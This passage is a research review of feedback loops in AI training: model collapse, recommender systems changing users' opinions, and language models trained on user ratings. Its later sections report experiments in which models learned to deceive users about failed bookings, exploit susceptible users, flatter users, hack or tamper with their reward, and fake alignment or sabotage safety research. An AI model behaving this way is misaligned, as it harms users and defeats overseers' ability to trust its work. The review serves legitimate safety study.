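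Keeping old data therefore makes the gap close more slowly. A developer who trains only on the newest text, a tenth of it fresh, halves the gap in seven rounds. But that calculation leaves out sampling error, which adds new random mistakes in every round and averages out only in a growing pool of data.

Turgeman and Tirer studied Gaussians fitted to a growing pool of data, accounting for sampling error and assuming the developer can't tell human from synthetic data. They found the same condition: the models converge to the truth if and only if the fresh data added in each round, measured as a share of the whole pool, sums to infinity over all rounds. If the batches are of equal size, any fixed fraction of fresh data above zero in each batch is enough. The fraction can even shrink in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of rounds, but shrinking in proportion to 1/√t is too fast.

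How fast the error falls depends on whether most of the new data are human. If they are, the squared error of the mean falls at the same rate as with purely human data, but from a higher level. If only a tenth of the new data are human, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data. This agrees with Hardt's figure, because halving the error itself means halving its square twice, which takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 times as much data. If only 1% are human, halving the squared error takes about 10^15 times as much data.

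Detectors are most useful when human data are scarce but not absent. In a pool of a million items with a fresh fraction of 10%, about 100,000 items are real. An estimate from the whole pool is about as accurate as one from 100 real items, so perfect detection would increase the effective sample size about a thousandfold.

Turgeman and Tirer also trained image generators repeatedly on mixed data. Every nonzero fraction of fresh images they tried led to better images than the first generator's, and larger fractions led to faster improvement. But when fresh images were scarce, the improvement eventually stopped, which the Gaussian theory doesn't predict. They suggest that their simple training method and small model may be responsible.

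The web probably still adds enough human text to satisfy the condition. In the illustration above, 60% of new pages contain no AI text, which is in the fast range. But the theory describes a model that can represent the truth exactly and trains on an unfiltered pool. Developers filter heavily, and much of the text that detectors flag is human writing that a model has edited.

### Several models that train on one another's text

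Text on the web comes from many models, so a model can also inherit the errors of a different one. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent this as a graph, with an arrow from each model or data source to every model that trains on its output. They define collapse as an error much larger than that of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. Under mild conditions, a model avoids collapse if every model that feeds into it, directly or through others, can be traced back to a stable source, such as human text.

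A model's errors can keep growing even if some of its training text is human. Suppose company A trains only on its own model's output, while company B trains half on A's output and half on human text. In the Gaussian example, A's squared error after 1,000 generations is about 10. B takes on half of A's deviation, so its squared error is a quarter of A's, about 2.5, and keeps growing. A real company would probably stop using A's text long before that, but it would first have to notice the problem.

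Using several models can also reduce the harm. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. In each of ten rounds, they pooled the models' outputs, shuffled them and divided them among the models again. The single model predicted real text best at first because it had the most data, but then deteriorated quickly. The group of four had the lowest average perplexity over all ten rounds. The group of 16 started badly, with a sixteenth of the data for each model, and improved over time.

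Having several models also helped when a tenth of the data in every round was real text. In the single-model case, the larger model deteriorated more, though the comparison was only between 125 million and 350 million parameters.

### What the progress of large models shows

If model-written text were making large models much worse at predicting text they haven't seen, the harm should appear in their pretraining loss, which measures that ability. Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have kept improving dramatically, even though a growing share of the web text they train on comes from earlier models.

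If a developer's loss on human text kept falling while AI text spread, that would be strong evidence against collapse in the first and third senses in the table. It would be weaker evidence on whether AI text does any harm, because better methods and more computing power could hide moderate harm. Testing for that would require training two similar models, one with AI text and one without. An average loss also can't show whether rare data have disappeared.

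If models wrote part of the test text, a falling loss may overstate the progress, since language models can generally predict each other's writing easily. Some detectors of AI text rely on this. Suppose a developer tests its models on its own code, half of it written by models. If the loss on that half falls from 0.8 to 0.4 while the loss on the human half stays at 1, the average falls from 0.9 to 0.7, although the models have become no better at predicting human code. Reporting separate losses for human and model-written code would avoid the problem.

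### Whether text about AI changes how models behave

A model can also learn from text how people expect AI systems to behave. The web contains many stories and articles in which AI systems deceive people or resist being switched off. If training on them leads a model to behave the same way, the result is called self-fulfilling misalignment. This could become a loop, because people write about current models' misbehaviour, and later models train on those reports.

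Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text without most of the discussion of AI. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor that serves its developers or one that serves the model's own goals. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any further training:

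| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence for harm from the added documents is fairly weak. They raised the rate by 6 points on the scenarios they covered but did not raise it on the others. After post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the model that had read about misaligned AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier to correct later. But adding such text in some other ways caused increases that lasted through post-training.

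Removing text about AI had a larger effect, which suggests that what people already write about AI makes models somewhat less aligned. But the crude filter removed about 9% of the pretraining data, including much neutral discussion of AI, so the effect isn't necessarily due to stories of misbehaviour.

Adding good examples helped most, and the benefit lasted through post-training. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the post-trained model with good examples chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its average performance on seven standard tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. Other language models had written all of the good examples, so model-written text made the later models safer on this measure. But the experiment only tested choosing between two written answers, which is much easier than behaving well over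 a long task.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a "student" copy of the same model named the owl as its favourite animal more often, by 48 percentage points. Misaligned behaviour passed through numbers in the same way.

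A model can also pass on a preference through ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) used teacher models that each favored one animal to paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and filtered out any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Student models trained on paraphrases from the teacher that favored dolphins chose dolphins 19 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was still 18 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and for owls it wasn't statistically significant.

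Researchers disagree about how a trait passes from the teacher model to the student. One explanation is that some words are entangled inside the model, so making one more likely also makes an unrelated one more likely. Another is that the trait passes through the few places where the teacher and student would write different things. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to the training method, LoRA, which leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. The correction's "rank" limits how complex it can be. They found that a preference for cats passed best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, while higher ranks weakened both. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

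The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. In one setup, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when tested with the same opening instruction used in training, and in about 13% when tested without one.

These findings concern animals, trees and bands, in models whose weights are public. Nief and colleagues couldn't check the strongest original results, which came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how the service works. Gisler and colleagues also used that service. The dispute is not settled for models fine-tuned through it, or for misaligned behaviour.

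Nief and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring for text on the web, though, because pretraining normally changes all of a model's weights, and web pages come from many different models and don't begin with one shared instruction. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model on the output of a close relative. Checking that output for signs of bad behaviour may not be enough, and Gisler and colleagues suggest also testing the teacher, the model that wrote it, and recording which model wrote each text.

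### People write and post differently too

All the conditions for recovery rely on human text that models don't affect. This assumption is already doubtful, partly because people use models to help write text they publish under their own names. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025, which found signs of AI use in about 9%. Even paying people to write doesn't guarantee human text. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33–46% of the crowd workers in a summarising task had used a language model.

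People also post less in some places where a model can answer their questions. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs studied Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there had fallen about 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and to mathematics forums, where it was less useful at the time. The questions and answers that people no longer post can't become training data for anyone else.

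Speech may be changing as well. In a 2024 study of academic talks on YouTube, Yakura and colleagues found that speakers used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, so the study doesn't prove that their own way of speaking had changed.

Hardt's calculation can include this influence. Suppose people's new writing moves a fifth of the way towards the current model's. Fresh text is then only four-fifths as effective at closing the gap, so a fresh fraction of 50% works like one of 40%. In a growing pool, halving the gap then requires multiplying the total number of rounds by 5.7 instead of 4. At a fresh fraction of 10%, the multiplier is about 5,800 instead of 1,000. Text from before 2022 is almost free of this influence, and the leading developers already have large collections of it,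 but it contains nothing about what has happened since.

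## Whether recommender systems change the people they learn from

Recommenders may change what people like and believe. Discussions often conflate three claims: that recommenders change people, that they then learn from the people they have changed, and that they learn to change people because their training rewards it. Each claim can be true without the next. A feed that showed posts in random order could change its readers' opinions without learning anything from them. A recommender trained only on the next click would learn from the changed readers, but its training wouldn't reward it for changing them.

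### What happened when X users switched feeds

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence that a deployed recommender changes opinions, which comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. X users could choose a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first, or an algorithmic feed, which reordered these posts, hid some and added others from accounts they didn't follow. The researchers, who worked independently of X, randomly assigned active American users to one of the feeds, paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and then asked about their opinions. Of these users, 4,965 completed the study.

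About three quarters of them had used the algorithmic feed before, so the random assignment created two experiments. One tested switching the algorithm on, among the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, and the other tested switching it off, among the remaining 3,759. The table shows the effects in percentage points:

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
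| Uses X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has an unfavourable view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

In the table, all the effects of switching on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off are. When Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, switching on moved it 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% range of 0.04 to 0.21. That would move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. The change is modest, but it took only seven weeks, and the average includes people who didn't stay on their assigned feed. Switching off moved the index by only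 0.02, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal as large as the effect of switching on.

Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

The algorithm also changed what people saw. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while the share of liberal posts was nearly the same in both. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organisations from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%.

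### Why switching off may not undo switching on

The most likely explanation for the difference is that people kept following the same accounts after they left the algorithmic feed. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative accounts, especially those of political activists, while people who switched away from it did not change the kinds of accounts they followed. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so the algorithm can still affect what people see after they switch it off.

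Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded both their chronological and algorithmic feeds, including the one they weren't using. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was later 9 percentage points higher for those assigned to the algorithm than for those who never switched. The sample for this comparison was small.

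The same explanation could account for an earlier result that seemed to show no political effect from feed algorithms. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, people used the platforms less and saw substantially different political content, but the academics detected no effect on users' polarisation or political attitudes. That experiment tested switching an algorithm off, which had no detectable effect on attitudes on X either, so the two results can both be right. If an algorithm has already changed which accounts people follow, that change remains after the algorithm is switched off, and the experiment would not measure it.

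Experiments in which people stopped using Facebook altogether fit this explanation, because leaving the platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. In 2018, leaving reduced political polarisation. In 2020, it reduced reported support for Trump, but by too little to meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. For example, people who like to control what they see may both prefer a chronological feed and react differently to an algorithm. Facebook and X also differ in their content and their owners' aims.

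A company that tests its recommender by switching it off for some users could therefore miss the largest effects. The retraining theorems for gradually changing environments assume that the influence of earlier models fades. On X, the algorithm's influence on people's opinions had not visibly faded after seven weeks without it.

### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, gave the formal definition of performative power, a firm's ability to change its participants' data. Let z(u) be the data that person u produces under the firm's current system, and z_f(u) the data that the same person would produce if the firm took action f instead. The firm's performative power is

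P = max_f (1/N) Σ_u E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where N is the number of people and dist is a chosen measure of distance. The investigator decides which actions and which data to consider, so a firm may have great power over clicks and little over opinions.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much a search engine can influence what people click, without the search engine's cooperation. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that randomly rearranged the page each time they searched and collected about 57,000 queries over five months. Moving Google's first result down one place reduced clicks on it by 42%, and moving it down two places reduced them by more than half. Moving it down and also adding advertisements or shopping boxes reduced its clicks by 66%, averaged over queries for which Google normally shows such boxes. The effect of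 position seemed even larger on Bing, but there were too few Bing searches to measure it precisely.

For example, suppose people click the first result in 40% of searches. A 42% reduction lowers this to 23.2%, so the search engine's power over this click is at least 16.8 percentage points. It could be higher because power is defined by the most influential action available to the firm, and the researchers tried only a few. For the same reason, a small effect in an experiment like this wouldn't show that a firm lacks power.

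The study arose from a legal dispute over how position in search results affects clicks. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Google disputed the Commission's analysis of that effect. The experiment supports the view that position strongly affects clicks. But a person who clicks whatever is at the top hasn't necessarily changed. If Google restored the old order, most clicks might return to their earlier pattern at once, unlike the opinions on X.

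### How interests could drift to extremes

When a platform retrains its recommender on behaviour that earlier versions have changed, the result depends on how people respond to seeing more of the same thing.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) represents a person's interest in each item as a number μ. The chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), which is 50% when μ is zero and higher when μ is positive. In the case that causes concern, a click raises μ by a small step and passing the item over lowers it by the same amount. When μ is zero, the average change is zero. With a step of 0.01, each showing raises μ by an average of 0.0046 at μ = 1, where the chance of a click is 73%, and by 0.009 at μ = 3, where it is 95%. Strong interests therefore grow faster than weak ones, and dislikes deepen in the same way.

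Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move arbitrarily far from where they started. They prove that this happens under fairly mild conditions if the platform keeps showing an item forever. The conditions are roughly that interest above some level always has a chance of rising further, and interest below it always has a chance of falling further. If each change in interest is also limited in size, and the average change away from the middle never becomes negligible, interest goes to one extreme and stays there.

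They then simulated a person who sees five of 100 items at a time. A recommender that was given the person's exact current interests, and always showed the five items that best matched them, made those interests drift faster than two standard learning methods that sometimes show items whose appeal is uncertain. Random recommendations caused the slowest drift. In this model, more accurate prediction speeds up drift because the recommender keeps choosing items that the person will probably click, and each click strengthens the interest that led to it.

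Exploration generally slows the drift, but a little of it can speed the drift up. Adding slight noise to the perfectly informed recommender made interests drift faster, because the noise helped it find items whose appeal grew more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift.

Even random recommendations eventually push a person's interests to extremes if the set of items is fixed, because the person keeps seeing the same ones. A steady supply of new items lets a platform limit how often anyone sees each one. In the simulations, new items stopped the drift under random recommendations and both learning methods, but didn't help when the recommender always showed whatever currently interested the person most.

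All of this assumes that exposure reinforces interest, but people also get bored. In a simpler version of the model, each showing multiplies the distance between a person's interest and its resting level by 1 + k. If k is 0.01, the distance doubles every 70 showings. If k is −0.01, it halves every 69 showings, and interest returns to its resting level whatever the recommender does. The theory doesn't determine whether k is positive or negative for political videos or cookery programmes, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people's interests can't be observed directly.

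### Diversity in simulated shops

Recommenders could make each person's choices more varied while making people as a group more alike. Suppose 100 people each buy only one product, each a different one, and a recommender persuades all of them to spend half their money on the same bestseller. Each person now buys two products instead of one, but the bestseller accounts for half of all sales.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in a simulated shop based on the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. For each purchase, a simulated customer either chose from 20 recommendations or chose independently, following a separate rule. The researchers retrained the recommenders every simulated month for two years and varied how often customers used the recommendations.

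The Gini coefficient, used here to measure diversity, is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when nearly all go to one product. When customers always followed recommendations, individual purchases were more even, with the average person's coefficient 11% to 35% lower than when customers never followed them, depending on the recommender. But for most recommenders, purchases across all customers became more concentrated. One of these, LightGCN, more than doubled the similarity between customers. The most accurate recommender, NeuMF, made customers less similar and left overall concentration about where it would have been without recommendations.

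However, the individual coefficient measures how evenly a person spreads purchases across the products they have bought, not how many different products they buy. Someone who buys two products five times each scores 0, while someone who buys one product ten times and nine others once each scores 0.43. By this measure, the first person's purchases are more diverse, although the second person bought more products.

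*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) revised the same group's earlier conclusion, using eight recommenders and adding listening records from the music site Last.fm. At the end of the two years, individual diversity was still often higher in simulations where people followed more recommendations, especially on Last.fm. But within each simulation, with the rate of following recommendations held fixed, individual diversity fell over time under every recommender. The apparent rise came from comparing different simulated populations at the end, rather than following each one over time.

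Individual diversity also fell when customers ignored every recommendation, so recommendations can't be the whole cause. The rule for independent choices may be responsible. It encourages repetition by drawing 40% of the options from products that are popular overall and another 40% from the person's own most frequent purchases. The measure may also contribute, because a person who has bought each product only once has a coefficient of 0, which repeat purchases can only raise.

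Concentration across the whole population depended on the setting. On the Amazon data, one recommender raised the overall coefficient from 0.71 when nobody followed its recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. The changes were much smaller on Last.fm, perhaps because listeners had far more artists to choose from and their listening histories overlapped less.

Simulations can show that a feedback loop would narrow people's choices if people behaved as assumed, but not that they do. Barlacchi and colleagues point out that their simulated customers ignore prices and have no brand loyalty. Field studies would be more convincing, but those they cite disagree about whether recommendations make individuals' choices more or less diverse. In a randomised experiment by Lee and Hosanagar on a retail site, recommendations made individuals' purchases more diverse but purchases overall less diverse.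 Studies of Spotify found that recommendations reduced the diversity of what individuals listened to.

### Whether recommenders learn to change people because it pays

The work on hidden incentives and changing reward functions showed that a recommender trained for long-term engagement can increase its reward by changing people's tastes. YouTube, Meta and other companies have developed recommenders that use reinforcement learning, so the incentive may well exist in practice. That doesn't establish whether these systems have changed people's tastes as a result.

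In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built a simulation in which users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved nearly everyone towards the same tastes. A recommender that maximised only immediate engagement pushed users the same way, but less strongly.

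The researchers proposed judging recommendations by more than the preferences that people end up with. They also used the preferences that people had at the start and those they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. Their modified recommender was trained to do well by all three standards. Higher numbers in the table mean that users with the stated preferences would value the recommendations more:

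| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement | Long-term, all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users have at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they had at the start | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The recommender trained for long-term engagement scores best by the usual standard, even though it ended up showing users things they would originally have seen no value in. The modified recommender gets about 30% less engagement but scores far better by the other two standards.

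A real company can't observe its users' preferences directly, and it would want to know about such effects before deployment. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a second model on 7,500 simulated histories, using only the lists that users saw and what they chose. This model inferred how preferences change and predicted how they would change under a new recommender. When the researchers trained recommenders on its predictions instead of on the simulated users, the modified version still scored 15.5 in total across the three standards, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary one. But the learned model had estimated the ordinary recommender's score at 7.2, so a company that relied on it would have chosen the right recommender while greatly underestimating how bad the other one was.

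The method also requires an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. Random recommendations are only a rough substitute for having no recommender, and the modified objective can discourage changes that people would welcome.

Other simulations have had similar results. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, describes one by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple recommender learned to polarise its simulated users. The simulation was designed so that users became more extreme when they saw opposing views, which made it possible to polarise them. Sparr deliberately rewarded recommenders for manipulating simulated users, but stressed that this did not prove that real platforms do it.

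None of these studies shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change people because doing so increases its reward. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The X experiment measured influence but did not identify its cause. Posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so a system that simply picked popular posts might have had the same effect on opinions. The preferences of X's owner could also have contributed.

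A firm with little performative power could not gain much by steering users. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the loss changes by at most M for each unit of change in the data, steering can improve on ordinary training by at most 4MP, where P is the firm's performative power. With M = 1 and P = 0.01, the gain is at most 0.04. Competition can weaken the incentive to steer. If 100 identical firms share users equally, each can affect only 1% of them and gains little by steering. Together, though, the firms still shape everyone's data, and if they colluded they would have the same incentive as a monopoly.

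A convincing test would compare two recommenders that predict clicks equally well, one trained on the next click and the other on engagement over several months. It would be strong evidence of a learned strategy if the second gave up immediate clicks to shift people towards tastes that increased later engagement, and stopped doing so when its training no longer counted that engagement. Outside researchers can't retrain X's recommender, but they can run similar experiments on chatbots trained on user ratings.

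## Whether language models learn to influence the source of their reward

During training, language models get most of their reward from human ratings, often through a second model trained to predict them, and from software that checks the results of tasks such as programming. A model can exploit a flaw in either source without changing it. If raters prefer long answers, longer answers earn more reward, and if a test covers only three inputs, a program that works for just those three will pass. The model can also tamper with the scoring process, for example by misleading a rater about what it did or by rewriting the test. Researchers often call both "reward hacking", so a high rate of reward hacking doesn't necessarily mean that a model tampers with its scoring.

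### Training on users' approval

Companies usually pay people to rate answers, but they can also collect free ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulations that training on such ratings can teach a language model to manipulate users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its answers. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, then collected new conversations with the retrained model.

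| Conversation | What the model learned to do | Why ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit | The user already wanted approval |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Claim that it succeeded, or talk the user out of booking | The user couldn't see the failure |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks | Users who tried it had a good experience at first and rated later answers higher |
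| A user asks about politics | Agree, however extreme the user's view | The user liked agreement |

The conversations about habits and politics ended after one answer, and users rated that answer according to wishes they already had, so in those conversations the model only exploited a flawed score. In the booking conversations, the model gave users false information, much as the agent in the grid world tapes pictures of diamonds to its camera. In the conversations about risky decisions, the model influenced what users did, which changed their later ratings.

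At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. Williams and colleagues then ran a more realistic version of the conversations about habits, in which only some users rewarded them. The model received a short description of each user, which suggested that the susceptible ones were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

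A hypothetical example shows how a model can gain reward by targeting such a small minority. Suppose a responsible answer pleases 60% of all users, while a harmful one pleases 90% of susceptible users and 10% of everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone harmful answers pleases 11.6% of users and giving everyone responsible answers pleases 60%. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please 60.6% by giving harmful answers only to susceptible users. The company's satisfaction figures would barely change, and if it checked 1,000 random conversations, only about 20 would contain the harmful advice.

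The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It improved the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before each round of training often helped, but in the booking conversations the trained model stopped lying and instead discouraged users from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination.

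Reading the model's reasoning might not have exposed the problem either. When the researchers let it reason before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, though its reasoning often showed that it was willing to deceive users, supposedly for their own benefit.

No real people took part in the study by Williams and colleagues, who describe its setup for risky decisions as unrealistic. They point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which used human raters and found that training on ratings can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

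### Whether larger models behave better

Llama-3-8B is small by current standards, so a more capable model might resist this kind of training or exploit it better. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on versions of the same conversations, in which half the users were susceptible. It measured how much more harmful each model's answers were for susceptible users than for the others.

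Whether larger models exploited susceptible users more depended on the type of conversation. When the chatbot played a therapist, larger models exploited these users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. Larger models exploited them more when the chatbot played a general assistant giving advice (+0.81) and on political questions (+0.72).

Two differences seem to explain the reversal. The therapist's instructions encouraged caution and identified vulnerable users, and larger models followed such cues better. The general assistant had to infer from writing style which users wanted validation, and larger models were better at that too. When the researchers gave the general assistant the therapist's role and descriptions, and removed the differences in writing style, the correlation came close to the one for therapy.

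The protection came from safety training, not from size alone. In the therapy conversations, two models with 7 billion parameters but no such training exploited users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The danger also did not show at the start of training. Three models from the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, initially treated the groups of users the same, but by the end of training the 4-billion model exploited susceptible users more than the family's two smallest models did.

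Eshuijs and colleagues used a training method that compares a few answers to the same prompt, so it rarely reinforces answers that the model almost never gives. The 2024 experiments trained on the best-rated conversations from a larger pool, so rare harmful answers were more likely to enter the training data. This may be one reason the earlier models became harmful so reliably.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

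A much milder version of this problem reached users in 2025. On 24 April, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

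According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse.

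OpenAI's early assessment covered several changes made at once, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, though it is consistent with the experiments with simulated users. By OpenAI's account, the model exploited a flawed score, but the company reports no evidence that the model singled out susceptible users or changed their judgement to earn better ratings.

OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users approved. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

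OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could discourage flattery that users soon tire of. But it also lengthens the horizon, and a long horizon is what let simulated recommenders gain by changing their users' tastes. A chatbot rewarded for users' satisfaction after six months could score well by being useful or by making them dependent on it.

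### Sycophancy in later models

Sycophancy didn't end with that update. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2 on 30 tasks. On average across the two models, the answers were sycophantic on the paper's two additional measures, flattery and agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites a study in which AI systems giving advice about personal relationships approved of users' actions more often than people did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical.

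*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of sycophancy by comparing 13 versions of models from five families, from the end of pretraining to release. Models that had only been through pretraining seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with post-training did. When the objection named an alternative, most of the post-trained versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training uses example answers as well as ratings, so the comparison doesn't prove that the ratings are the cause.

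Friendliness may be part of the cause. *Pander Score* (2026) cites an April 2026 *Nature* article by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) measured how far six models' answers shifted when the user's wording implied one view or its opposite. Telling the models not to be sycophantic reduced the shift moderately and sometimes backfired. Having them consider what they would answer if the user had assumed the opposite brought the shift close to zero, and they still responded to real evidence. This corrects the symptom in the models tested, but later training could undo the correction if a company keeps rewarding agreement.

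### From passing bad tests to altering the reward

Software that scores a model's work usually checks only part of what developers want, though it seems harder to flatter than a person. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to abuse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the result as an escalation in which models that had learned simple forms of gaming were more likely to exploit the scoring in later tasks, and some then tampered with their own reward without being trained to.

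That was early evidence of a model altering the scoring process, but Denison and colleagues had designed the series of tasks to produce this behaviour. Even so, it appeared only in "very rare cases", according to Williams and colleagues. Even rare tampering matters during training, however. If a model tampers once in 10,000 attempts, it will do so about ten times in 100,000 attempts, and if tampering earns full reward, training will make it more common.

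In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models in programming environments from the company's own production training that were open to reward hacking. Models that learned to hack there also behaved badly in other settings, where they sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims. This was surprising because much of the original hacking only exploited flawed tests, and the other behaviour had nothing to do with passing them.

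Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable largely removed this wider effect. The model still hacked, but it didn't become broadly misaligned. One explanation is that hacking teaches a model to be the kind of assistant that breaks rules, but only if the hacking goes against its instructions.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with an open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests accepted only wrong answers, and hinted at ways to cheat. The model could exploit the tests by supplying the expected answers directly, or interfere with the scoring by stopping the program before the checks ran. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training. Misalignment rose in those runs as cheating became more common, and stayed low in the other runs.

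With the permissive framing, the models that hacked scored about as well on alignment as models that had never hacked. But Jose and Stastny mention another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, in which the framing had no measurable benefit, so its effect may depend on the model or the details of the training.

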